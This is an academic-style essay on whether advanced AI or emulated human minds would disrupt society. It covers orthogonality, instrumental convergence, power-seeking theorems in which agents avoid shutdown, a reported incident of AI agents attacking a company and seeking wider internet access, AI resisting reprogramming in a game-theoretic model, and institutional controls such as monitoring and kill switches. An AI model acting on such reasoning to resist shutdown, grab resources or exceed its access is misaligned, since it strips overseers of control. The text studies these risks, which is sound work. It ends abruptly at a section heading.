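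Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. For other goals, his best argument involves an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose engineers connect an oracle to an ordinary system that has some goal G. The system asks which action would best achieve G and then takes it, so the pair acts as a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who thinks that high intelligence rules out G must therefore believe that nobody could build an oracle.

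This is a good argument that such minds are possible, but it doesn't show that they are likely. Armstrong notes that a particular team with particular aims will build the first advanced AIs, and treats the thesis mainly as a warning to that team. So Step 1 shows only that a wider mind might not care about people.

The examples also fit claim B badly. Anyone can understand the goal of counting sand and, with enough patience, pursue it, so it lies within the human range. The sand-counter is frightening because it has no other goal. A wider-than-human mind, by definition, pursues more kinds of goals than people can, whereas the standard example of a dangerous mind pursues only one. People have dangerous goals too. To show how varied an AI's goals could be, Armstrong lists human motives, including those of serial killers and of crowds who enjoyed public executions, and points out that a brain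 emulation could share the goals of any human.

The orthogonality thesis applies to both biological and mechanical minds, but Bostrom does distinguish minds that evolved from minds that somebody designed. He would expect an intelligent alien to care about food, injury and offspring, and a social alien perhaps to resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things. An emulation running on a chip might inherit the evolved motives of the person it copied, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them, and a bioengineer might one day produce designed motives in living tissue. Today a mind's material is a rough guide to its motives, but only because every natural brain has evolved, so the material indicates where the mind came from.

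### Different goals, similar means

Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal: survival, keeping its present goals, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources. Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to seek these without limit. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them, use more resources to check that there were 32, and keep checking as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued.

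Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador objected in *Scientific American* in 2019 that such fears confuse intelligence with animal instinct. They argued that the urge to dominate evolved in social animals because it helped them survive, so a machine that did not evolve this way has no reason to have it. Bostrom's paper already contains a reply. People have no instinct for filling in tax returns, but they do it because not doing so would interfere with much else that they want. Likewise, a designed mind could seek power without craving it. LeCun and Zador are still right that such a mind could lack one of the motives that make powerful humans dangerous, but it might also lack the sympathy and concern for reputation that restrain them.

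Instrumental convergence is the thesis that nearly all final goals require the same means, such as energy and materials. The more this holds, the less a mind's potential for disruption depends on whether its final goals lie inside or outside the human range. In one respect, minds that want different things should get on better than minds that want the same things. A mind that cared only about patterns in deep-sea sound would not want anyone's job or social status, while an emulation of an ambitious lawyer might want both. But if both minds need energy and materials to pursue their goals, both will compete with people for them.

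What a mind is made of affects what survival means for it. Bostrom points out that intelligent software can move between computers or copy itself, so it may care little about any particular machine but a great deal about whether its goals persist. A biological mind has only one body, and police and courts rely on this when they threaten people with prison. The same threat might not deter a program with copies elsewhere.

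### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this reasoning into mathematics. Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states and moves between them by choosing actions. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

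where the average runs over many possible goals. V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each turn of delay. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which they subtract because the agent is already there and has no control over it. The fraction converts the total into reward per turn.

Suppose a robot can be in a workshop or switched off. From the workshop, it can stay where it is or move to the garden permanently. Once switched off, it stays off. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The workshop has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, because the robot can choose between the workshop and the garden.

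If the robot cares only about its average reward over the long run, all that matters is where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of them, so the robot should avoid shutdown in the other four. The general proof also works by rearranging rewards. Whenever the smaller set of options is best, swapping its rewards with those of matching states in the larger set makes the larger set best. The larger set is therefore at least as good as the smaller one in at least half of the arrangements. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the figure to at least three-quarters in a small example with more alternatives to shutdown. It also suggests that perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

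These results apply to any substrate, but we can learn little from them about range. The Legg–Hutter score averages a mind's performance over environments. POWER averages a position's value over goals, on the assumption that whoever occupies the position plays perfectly. Range could affect the mathematics only by giving a mind more options, and a tool can sometimes provide the same options. Someone who can navigate by sonar can cross a dark room, but a torch makes that possible too.

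Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real agents rarely see everything or act perfectly, and that designers do not choose goals at random. They add that they do not yet understand formally when an agent's search for power takes power from others. The theorems also imply some considerate behaviour. A robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

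### From useful to likely

Step 3 is the weakest of the four. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument therefore requires agents that care too little about people to stop short of disempowering them.

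Evidence that training produces such agents was thin when Thorstad wrote. He discusses an agent that put a bucket over its head when researchers rewarded it for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes. He also told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that a model can recognise what people would object to, but the orthogonality thesis allows for a mind that understands morality perfectly and ignores it.

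A larger example followed in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate, later said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that the agents had also worked to get better internet access because it might be generally useful. That looks like instrumental convergence in practice, though on a far smaller scale than disempowering humanity.

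Other critics question how much the convergence thesis predicts. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards certain choices, without guaranteeing them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that some incentives do not depend on how likely each goal is. If a goal takes a year of operation, an agent switched off after a month must achieve less of it. But the paper concedes that this shows only the direction of the incentive. The preference for staying on might be too slight to outweigh anything else the agent cared about.

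Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis that they will. He models agents with randomly generated preferences over outcomes and finds that power, on several definitions, is useful to most of them. However, we often can't tell which of two options offers more power without knowing the agent's goals. A choice between great wealth and great scientific knowledge might be one such case. The prediction that an agent will pursue power is firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

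Tarsney's result implies that the agent's surroundings matter. Bostrom similarly allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent with rivals of similar strength. Both points suggest that a mind's power relative to everyone else's matters more than its range.

### Rough equality

Hume reached a similar view by thinking about weaker creatures instead of stronger ones. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined a species that lived among people and could reason, but was so much weaker in body and mind that it could never make us feel the effects of its resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not apply to them and they would have no rights or property. Society, he wrote, "supposes a degree of equality". He argued that rules of justice exist because they are useful, and he saw no use for them when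 one side can take whatever it wants without consequence.

*Hume on Resentment* points out that such creatures can still obey orders, give up possessions and resent their position. They remain outside the conventions that create rights because they had no part in making them.

Hume applied the idea to animals, and then to people. He wrote that Europeans' "great superiority" over the Indians had tempted them to imagine that they stood towards the Indians as people stand towards animals, and they had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He also noted that men in many nations denied women property. In both cases the two groups were biological and had the same human range, so a difference in power was enough for one to deny the other justice. But Hume added that women commonly came to share men's rights through charm and persuasion, although men had the greater force. A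 weaker group's prospects therefore depend partly on what the stronger group cares about.

If a much stronger mind appeared, humans would be in the position of Hume's creatures. Hume's argument also casts doubt on claim A, that a human-like mind on a new substrate would integrate. A single emulation running on somebody else's computer could not resist its owner, who could pause or delete it at will. It might fail to integrate because it was too weak to demand a place in society.

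One difficulty for Hume is that infants cannot resist anyone, yet modern law lets them own property. A defender could reply that they have parents, and that adults who can resist made the rules on their behalf. In that case, a weak group can have rights if it has strong allies. (Trade might also protect it, if the stronger side gains from dealing with it.)

Hibbard considers how the law might treat minds of very unequal intelligence, and cites children and animals as precedents for giving them different rights. Guardians are legally expected to act in a child's interests, and children gain full rights when they grow up, whereas people can legally buy and sell most animals. Humans living alongside far more intelligent minds would presumably prefer guardianship, though they would never outgrow it. Hibbard wants people to negotiate changes to the social contract in advance to preserve human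 dignity.

The range of intelligence matters in itself, because Hibbard expects that only the best minds will learn certain languages. People who could not understand the language of laws and contracts could not really consent to them, even if its speakers treated them kindly.

### Independence from human society

The philosopher David Roden's *disconnection thesis*, in *Posthuman Life* (2014), defines posthumans by their ability to live outside the human system, rather than by strength or intelligence. Roden calls this system the "wide human", which includes biological humans and the tools, institutions and domesticated animals that exist to serve human purposes. Posthumans descend from it, through biology or manufacture, and technical change makes them able to live outside it. He compares them to feral animals, which descend from farm stock but no longer depend on a farm.

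Under this definition, a posthuman could be an altered human, an emulation or a machine, and a mind wider than the human range is neither necessary nor sufficient. A colony of emulations that ran its own power stations and chip factories for its own purposes could be posthuman even if every member thought like an ordinary human. A machine that read genomes directly but worked only for a hospital would still belong to the human system.

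Independence alone need not disrupt society, since a posthuman group might leave. But Roden thinks nobody can work out in advance what posthumans would value, because nothing in the definition confines them to human ways of thinking. On his account, what a mind is made of also has some practical importance. An animal can live on plants and water, while a mind on chips needs an electricity supply and some of the most complicated factories in the world. A biological mind may therefore be able to leave human society more easily than an electronic one.

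### Many dimensions, and limits on power

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, disputes step 4 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale on which a machine could be "smarter than humans". A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which most people could not do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly also denies that human minds are general, and expects AI to produce many specialised kinds of thinking.

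This is a good objection to ranking minds on a single scale from mouse to Einstein and beyond. It is weaker against the idea of a wider mind, which already has types of information as separate dimensions. It also doesn't show that humans are safe, if Yampolskiy is right that a machine needs to surpass humans in only a few domains to be dangerous.

Kelly has a separate argument against claim C, that the substrate makes no difference. Any computer can in theory run any program, but only with unlimited time and memory. With realistic limits, he thinks the material shapes the thinking, so only something very like living tissue would think very much like a person. If he is right, minds on silicon would tend to be unlike ours, and a faithful emulation of a human mind might never be practical. His argument remains a conjecture about engineering limits.

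Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the important property is power rather than intelligence, where power is the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so it can also make people more powerful. Whether an AI becomes powerful in its own right depends on what people allow it to control.

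They therefore look for safety outside the mind itself, in measures organisations can take, such as auditing an AI, monitoring it, giving it only the access it needs for a task, and installing devices that halt it when something goes wrong. They doubt that a company would give an AI control of anything important before it had proved reliable in less critical work, where one as literal-minded as the paperclip-maker would already have failed. They also expect change to be slow, because organisations have to adapt. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity, since they first had to redesign their factories around it.

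This is probably the strongest case against claim B, because it would apply even to a mind with a very wide range. Its weakness is that it assumes institutions will keep enforcing the limits. A company that gives its AI more access may outperform a cautious rival, and an AI that performs well in small tasks might behave differently when more is at stake. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any single system seizing control.

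Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out politics. People who see their influence shrinking may change the technology's course by organising, striking or voting. But he also argues that the expectation of advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before the AI exists, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank by causing its customers to withdraw their money. He offers historical analogies but does not estimate how likely this is. If he is right, some disruption would depend on what people believe about a new mind, whatever its actual range.

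### A human-like mind with the same power

To see which arguments depend on range, suppose engineers copy an ambitious general's mind into a computer, and a government gives the copy control of its army and banks. The copy's motives and range are human, and only its power is unusual.

| Argument | Main source of disruption | Does it apply to the general's copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality and instrumental convergence (Bostrom) | A goal with no competing concern for people, and the ability to pursue it | Only if the general has such a goal |
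| Power-seeking theorems (Turner and colleagues) | A position that offers more options | Yes, if the copy pursues its goals well |
| Rough equality (Hume) | A large difference in strength | Yes |
| Unequal legal rights (Hibbard) | A large difference in intelligence, and languages others cannot learn | No |
| Disconnection (Roden) | Independence from human society | Only if it could survive without human support |
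| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Power that institutions fail to limit | Yes |

Most of the arguments depend on motives or power, and a human-like mind could be dangerous in either respect. The general's copy might still be safer than a sand-counter with the same army, because it would probably care about some people. This supports a modest version of claim A, but only for human-like minds with no more power than an ordinary newcomer.

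Range can still matter, because a mind that uses information nobody else can use has an advantage it might turn into power, and may also be harder to supervise. Narayanan and Kapoor's audits depend on people being able to tell when something has gone wrong. Regulators can often do this without following a system's reasoning. For example, they approve drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because a trial shows whether patients recover. They would have more trouble with harm that appeared only in a kind of information people cannot perceive, since they would first have to suspect it and then build an instrument to detect it.

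## Economic and legal models of human-like minds that can be copied

The general's copy was dangerous because a government gave it an army. Claim A is that a human-like mind on a new substrate would integrate. We can test it without the army by imagining that engineers emulate an office clerk with ordinary ambitions and no special power. (Whether anyone could do this is a question for neuroscience.) The emulation would have the clerk's range and motives, so if it still disrupted society, the cause would have to be something that comes with running on a computer.

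In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a "Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination". Under this principle, two beings that function alike and have identical experiences have equal moral status, even if one is made of neurons and the other of chips. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare rejecting this principle to racism, because they think the difference between silicon and carbon matters no more in itself than skin colour does. They add a similar principle about origins, under which a mind that somebody designed has the same moral status as an identical mind that was born.

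The principle does not imply that a computer could be conscious, or that it could do everything a brain does. It also concerns how people ought to treat a mind, which is a different matter from what happens once the mind arrives. Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves describe ways in which minds on computers could upset rules that work well for humans. Suppose the emulated clerk runs a thousand times faster than a living brain, commits a crime and gets four years in prison. If the court counts calendar years, the clerk will experience four thousand years of prison. If it counts years as the clerk experiences them, the clerk will be out in a day and a half. Equal moral status does not tell the judge which to choose. (Bostrom and Yudkowsky put forward the view that experienced time is what counts, but do not argue for it.)

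### What the clerk gains by becoming software

Genewein and colleagues list six digital advantages of AI systems in general, but a faithful copy of a brain would have only some of them.

| Digital advantage | Would the emulated clerk have it? |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Only by running faster. The clerk still reads line by line, while a language model can take in several books in seconds |
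| Faster internal processing | Yes, on a faster computer |
| Larger working memory | No. The copy has the clerk's memory, and enlarging it would mean redesigning the brain |
| Moving between computers | Yes |
| Lossless copying | Yes, including everything the clerk has learned |
| Sharing experience | Mostly no. Copies start with the same past but then learn separately |

Identical AI systems can pool what they learn, because engineers can average the changes that training makes to each one. Two copies of an emulated brain would become different after copying, and there is no obvious way to average their memories. But an employer could get much of the same benefit by training one emulated clerk thoroughly and then copying her.

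So the clerk gains speed, mobility and the ability to multiply, but no new type of information or kind of goal. For example, she still cannot navigate by sonar and wants a pay rise. Claim A therefore depends on whether a society can absorb people who are fast and easy to copy.

### Hanson's economy of emulations

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, approaches this with a standard growth equation:

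Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is total output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to its input, so 1% more labour raises output by about α%. Hanson's main change is to write L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is labour by machines intelligent enough to replace people. The human population grows slowly regardless of economic conditions, but investors can increase U as fast as needed to meet demand.

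Hanson assumes that manufacturers can produce new machines instantly, that interest rates stay constant, and that technology improves at a steady rate however large the economy becomes. He sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. The human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, while the price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. The growth rate is then

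(1% + h × 1.5% + c × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − c)

where h is the share of production that depends on human numbers and c is the share that depends on computers. Without intelligent machines, h is 0.25 and c is 0.02, and the economy grows by 4.3% a year. When machines can do all human work, labour's 0.25 moves from h to c. The growth rate rises to 45%, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

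Growth accelerates in this calculation because people can manufacture workers instead of spending twenty years raising and educating them, even though no worker becomes any cleverer. The economy would grow more than sixfold during a four-year parliamentary term, and it is hard to imagine tax law or town planning keeping up.

Wages fall in the same model. Investors can buy either ordinary computers or machine workers, and they move money between the two until both earn the same return. This ties the wage to the price of a computer, so the wage halves every two years and falls to one thirty-second of its original level after a decade. Hanson concludes that wages might drop below what a human needs to live. Human incomes could still rise quickly if people kept a constant share of the capital, because they would live on profits and rents.

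Two of Hanson's variations give different results. If customers insist on human service for some jobs, perhaps for status, and h stays at 0.05, output doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it. If technology improves faster as people gain experience of production, the results become very sensitive to human labour's exponent. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model has no steady growth rate. This sensitivity makes the results a poor basis for forecasting dates. Hanson also cited his own projection from historical trends, in which the median date for a shift to doubling every year or two was around 2025, but no such shift has occurred.

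Hanson's explanation of why emulations in particular would cause a sudden change is more persuasive than the dates. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he pictures human tasks as land and machine ability as a rising sea. Earlier machines took over a few tasks at a time and often made related tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists and designers. An emulation, however, is about as good as a person at almost everything a person does. The remaining human tasks then form a wide plateau just above the water, and a small fall in the cost of emulations floods most of it at once.

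On this account, the clerk is disruptive because she is so much like other people. A mind that could read sonar but not run an office would not affect most office workers.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, extends the model to a whole society of emulations, or "ems". They typically run about a thousand times faster than humans and work in virtual offices. Employers make many copies of the most productive workers, so most wages go to the copies of about a thousand people, and many copies exist for only a few hours to finish one task. Competition pushes nearly all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware. The economy doubles every few weeks. Hanson bases this estimate partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods and partly on past growth rates. Output doubled about every 900 years under farming and now doubles about every 15 years.

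Ordinary humans in the book earn no wages, but as a group they grow rich because they own property in a booming economy. Hanson compares them to retired people today, whom workers rarely kill or rob. He advises readers to diversify their assets away from wages. This is sensible for people who have assets, but someone who owns nothing but her ability to work would have no income from wages or property, and would need charity or a government that taxed the owners.

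A critique at Econlib (2016) argued that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence needed to support his claim of an economy doubling every month. The objection is fair, since the historical pattern consists of very few transitions. Another Econlib (2016) post criticised his reassurance that near-subsistence wages have been normal for most humans and animals in history, and doubted that any parent would find this comforting. The disagreement is partly about tone. *What the Future Holds* describes a conversation in which Hanson and a sceptical colleague nearly agreed on the outcome, with humans living well above subsistence and vastly outnumbered by intelligent machines that earn only enough to keep running.

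A more serious problem is the book's assumption that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. This now looks doubtful, since Genewein and colleagues regard current models as already superhuman in many respects. Cheaper software might take over clerical jobs before any clerks are scanned. The reasoning about wages would then apply to that software, whose motives need not be human.

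### A million copies and a wage of $2

If a company ran a million copies of the clerk and doubled the number every six months, after five years it would have just over a billion (ten doublings, and 2^10 = 1,024), or about one for every eight people now alive.

Software could multiply much faster. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest a doubling time of minutes or hours, because a new copy can copy itself at once, without having to grow up first. But every copy needs a computer, so hardware limits the growth. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year, which is close to the 3.75-fold annual growth that recent trends in hardware prices and spending produce together. If the company's annual budget for renting computers stayed level, its workforce would grow only as fast as computing power per dollar, which rises 1.5-fold a year, and its million clerks would become 7.6 million in five years.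 Reaching a billion depends on investors continuing to pay for more hardware, which they will do only while copies earn more than they cost.

Suppose a copy can do an hour of human work for $2, a price that covers the computer, the electricity and a normal profit. An employer who pays a human $30 for the same hour could save $28 by switching. As long as copies earn more than $2 an hour, their owners have a reason to make more of them and undercut one another, so the price falls towards $2. A human clerk must then find different work or accept about $2 an hour, which is about $4,000 for a full-time year of 2,000 hours.

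Scarce computing power would prevent copies from driving down human wages. If there were only enough computers to run a thousand copies, employers would bid for those copies, which would end up doing the most valuable work, perhaps at $200 an hour. Most of that would go to the computers' owners. Nobody could hire another copy for $2 an hour, so human clerks elsewhere would keep their wages.

Wages would therefore change drastically with a billion ordinary emulations but very little with a single brilliant one. An immigrant with the clerk's skills also competes with her, but he is only one worker and adds demand for food, housing and haircuts.

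### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do is the principle of *comparative advantage*. Even a worker who is worse at every task can trade profitably, because the gains from trade depend on how much each side gives up to do one task instead of another.

Suppose a fast emulation can write 100 reports or check 50 invoices in an hour, while a human can write one report or check five invoices. The emulation is better at both tasks. But in the time it takes to check one invoice, it could write two reports, whereas the human could write only a fifth of a report in the time she takes to check one. Both gain if they exchange one report for each checked invoice, because the emulation gives up one report per invoice instead of two, and the human gets five reports for an hour's work instead of one.

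Comparative advantage does not guarantee the human a minimum wage. Nobody will pay her more per invoice than an emulation charges, and the emulation checks ten times as many invoices an hour, so she can earn at most a tenth of its hourly price. If an hour of emulation costs $2, she can earn at most 20 cents an hour. If computers are so scarce that it costs $500, her limit is $50. Her comparative advantage is the same in both cases, but only the $50 wage would cover her rent.

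Comparative advantage protects wages while machine time is expensive, but copying emulations makes it cheap. Comparative advantage also implies only that people are better off trading with emulations than not trading with them, which does not mean they will be as well off as before emulations existed. Emulations need electricity and space for their computers, and they might outbid people for both.

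### Growth models of artificial general intelligence

Recent models apply similar reasoning to AGI, whether or not it resembles a human brain. They differ mainly in what they predict will remain scarce.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that wages could fall because physical capital may not keep up with the number of workers. If the number of workers grows faster than the other things they need, each additional worker adds less to output, just as a tenth cook adds little in a kitchen with one stove, and wages fall for human and artificial workers alike. The world's supply of computing power routinely doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would require years of planning and permits. On this view, the owners of railways, land and power stations would profit from AGI, much like the human owners in Hanson's economy. The argument weakens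 if AGI workers also become good at building railways, although permits would still cause delays.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats human attention as the scarce resource. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. Cheap automation benefits society when verification is affordable. When verification is too expensive, firms still have a reason to deploy the system, because they collect the gains while everyone shares the risk. Pay for any measurable task falls towards the cost of computing, however much training the task once required. People who can check the machines' work and accept legal responsibility for it do better.

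However, the supply of such people may shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so automating their jobs prevents the next generation of experts from developing. Senior staff write down what they know, and this becomes training data for their replacements. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns of a "Hollow Economy" in which measured output rises sharply but much of it is not what anyone wanted.

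An emulation would weaken this bottleneck. The model relies on machines lacking embodied human experience, but an emulated auditor could have thirty years of it, and her employer could copy her. That would end the shortage of checkers and one of the last well-paid human occupations. However, a thousand copies of one auditor would all miss the same fraud. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes a similar point about AI systems that check other AI systems. Employers might therefore still pay for variety, though they could get it by scanning several auditors.

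The kind of mind also affects how quickly the $2 wage would fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of AI work falls fourfold a year, and at that rate $2 of work would cost about 3 cents after three years. They also cite studies in which the price of reaching a given test score has fallen between fivefold and thirteenfold a year. Much of that decline comes from better algorithms, and an emulation would benefit less from these because its program must follow a particular brain. If only hardware became cheaper, an hour of the emulation's work would fall from $2 to about 26 cents after five years. The emulated clerk would therefore still be a substantial threat to wages, though a slower one than AI built from scratch.

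### Law in place of shared values

If people live on what they own, their safety depends on whether the new minds respect ownership. In a blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argues that a law acceptable to both sides would matter more than shared values. He asked his students what kind of robots they would like, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones with low status. When he asked how they would treat him if he became a robot, they said he should lose all human privileges.

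Hanson replies with a comparison to migration. Someone choosing a new country would want one where she could prosper without fearing for her life or property, not one whose inhabitants were sickly and stupid. She would likewise want immigrants to be capable and law-abiding. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, he would want them to be as capable as possible, so that they make good trading partners. Once they far surpass people, humans would be like retirees in a foreign country. A retiree has few skills to offer, but she can live comfortably if the residents settle their own disputes by the same law that protects her savings.

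Hanson makes the same case in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who described an ideal of AI systems that provably keep benign values and pass them to every system they create. Hanson thinks it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. He also thinks social ties help keep the peace. In the IEEE Spectrum article he points out that nobody expects short people to murder tall people in their sleep, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry. Wars usually occur between groups that live apart, so robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone.

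This supports part of claim A, since human-like minds might live among people without violence. But integration, as defined at the start, also requires existing institutions to change only gradually, and the economy in Hanson's peaceful scenario doubles every few weeks.

Hanson's critics worry that the law would not last. A reader commenting on *Prefer Law to Values* argued that fair markets have existed only where something prevented the powerful from cheating, so the law must stop power from concentrating. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that a powerful mind gains by taking a person's property if the property, minus the cost of taking it, is worth more than what the person would produce with it. Cheap and efficient AI makes that more likely, because a much more productive replacement for the person is always available. The post nevertheless partly accepts Hanson's view, which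 its writer had previously thought unlikely.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* raises a different objection, that the large benefits of trading with the world economy would be nothing compared with those of having a world economy devoted to pleasing you. Good values would therefore be worth more than good law, if anyone knew how to instil them. Society could have both, and an emulation would at least start with values that people recognise.

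### Salib and Goldstein's case for private-law rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to make the legal argument. They consider AIs that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have moderate power in the real world. These conditions don't require an intelligence wider than the human range. An emulated clerk who wanted to avoid deletion could meet them if she gained enough power.

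Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law, humans and AIs face a *prisoner's dilemma* in which each side can attack or remain peaceful. For each side, the best outcome is to attack while the other remains peaceful, followed by mutual peace, then mutual conflict, and finally being attacked while remaining peaceful. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so both attack, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual conflict.

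The law contributes to this by making AIs the property of the companies that build them. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI cannot achieve its goals if the company switches it off or reprograms it, so it has a reason to resist. Resistance gives the company, and perhaps the government, a reason to act sooner and more forcefully. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects the company to shut it down.

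Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They do not think a right against arbitrary shutdown would solve the problem, because humans could not credibly promise to honour it as AIs grew stronger, and because it helps one side only at the expense of the other. Nobody could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, since a breach would leave no one to go to court. But people could enforce billions of small agreements, such as one in which humans provide computing power in return for a cancer treatment. Each exchange leaves both sides better off, so a side that attacks gives up all the exchanges that would have followed. Each side then gains more from mutual peace than from a successful attack. Fines can also deter an AI that owns property, because it has something to lose.

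A simplified model shows where this argument might fail. Suppose trade with humans is worth a fixed amount each year to the AIs, and they value each year 5% less than the one before. All trade from now on is then worth twenty years' gains to them. Peace is the better choice for them unless what they could seize, minus what they would lose by fighting, is worth more than that. As AIs improve, the annual gain from human labour may shrink, while human land and power stations remain just as worth seizing. Salib and Goldstein answer that comparative advantage will keep people useful for longer than many expect, because AI time may become too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. As the invoice example shows, this works only if AI time remains scarce.

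Speed could also weaken the incentive. If a mind ran a thousand times faster than people and discounted the future by 5% for each year it experienced, it would value all future trade about as much as one calendar week of trade. An emulation that expected to live for millennia might be more patient, but nobody knows how patient a sped-up person would be, and the model depends on that.

Another objection is that AIs would use their earnings to become powerful enough to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that some risk remains, but argue that where the rights make any difference, the incentives they create should on balance reduce conflict.

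### Rights for minds that can be copied

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that an AI can be a legal person and still have an off-switch, which people may need if it becomes dangerous. Human rights conflict all the time and courts balance them, so an AI's rights need not be absolute either. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that switching an AI off for a while may do it no lasting harm. If the police paused an emulated clerk for a month, she would lose contact with her friends, but she would not age, and a court could order her restored. The same paper suggests that a stable legal status may give advanced AIs a reason to cooperate.

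*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) gives a less optimistic account of cases in which nobody can tell whether an AI is a person. If people deny it rights, they may be treating a person as disposable property. If they grant it full rights, even a safety test that places it in invented situations might violate those rights. An emulation of a known human would have a stronger claim to rights than most software, but people who believe no computer can be conscious would still reject that claim.

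Copying causes more trouble for the law than pausing does. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that each AI should own the data that encode its mind and the computing resources it needs to exist, but leaves open how to count AIs that can multiply. If every copy of the clerk has a right to a computer, she can create new obligations for everyone else by copying herself. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an emulation who wants as large a clan as possible and whose copies all share the wish. The clan soon cannot pay for its electricity, so a welfare system that guarantees everyone the necessities of life has to pay instead. If the clan grows faster than the economy, the welfare system runs out of money. Rich societies now let people have as many children as they like and support children whose parents cannot, but they could not do both for a population of minds that doubles in hours.

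Voting has the same weakness, because a million copies that double every six months would number 64 million after three years, enough to outvote the citizens of most countries. Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly, and considers weighting votes by speed, which would require intrusive monitoring. Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary for peace. Withholding those rights might keep elections stable, but the emulated clerk would be a permanent resident who pays taxes but can never vote, while an immigrant can usually become a citizen.

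The most direct solution is to limit copying. If the law allowed only one running copy of each person, at human speed, the clerk would put about as much pressure on wages and elections as one immigrant does, and claim A would be plausible for her. Hanson doubts that the limit would hold, because enforcing it would need strong global coordination and close surveillance. Employers could hire labour at $2 an hour in any country that permitted copying, and on the black market elsewhere.

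## History and evolution as natural experiments

No society has yet had to absorb a brain emulation or a machine superintelligence, but established populations have met capable newcomers many times. Modern humans spread across continents full of large animals and into Neanderthal territory. Much later, Spaniards landed in Mexico and Cuban refugees landed in Florida. Researchers call such events *natural experiments* because they were unplanned but changed something sharply enough to allow a comparison. All the newcomers were biological, so these cases can't test claim C, that the substrate makes no difference. They bear on claims A and B because some newcomers had a much wider range than the populations they met and others had the same range.

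### The spread of *Homo sapiens*

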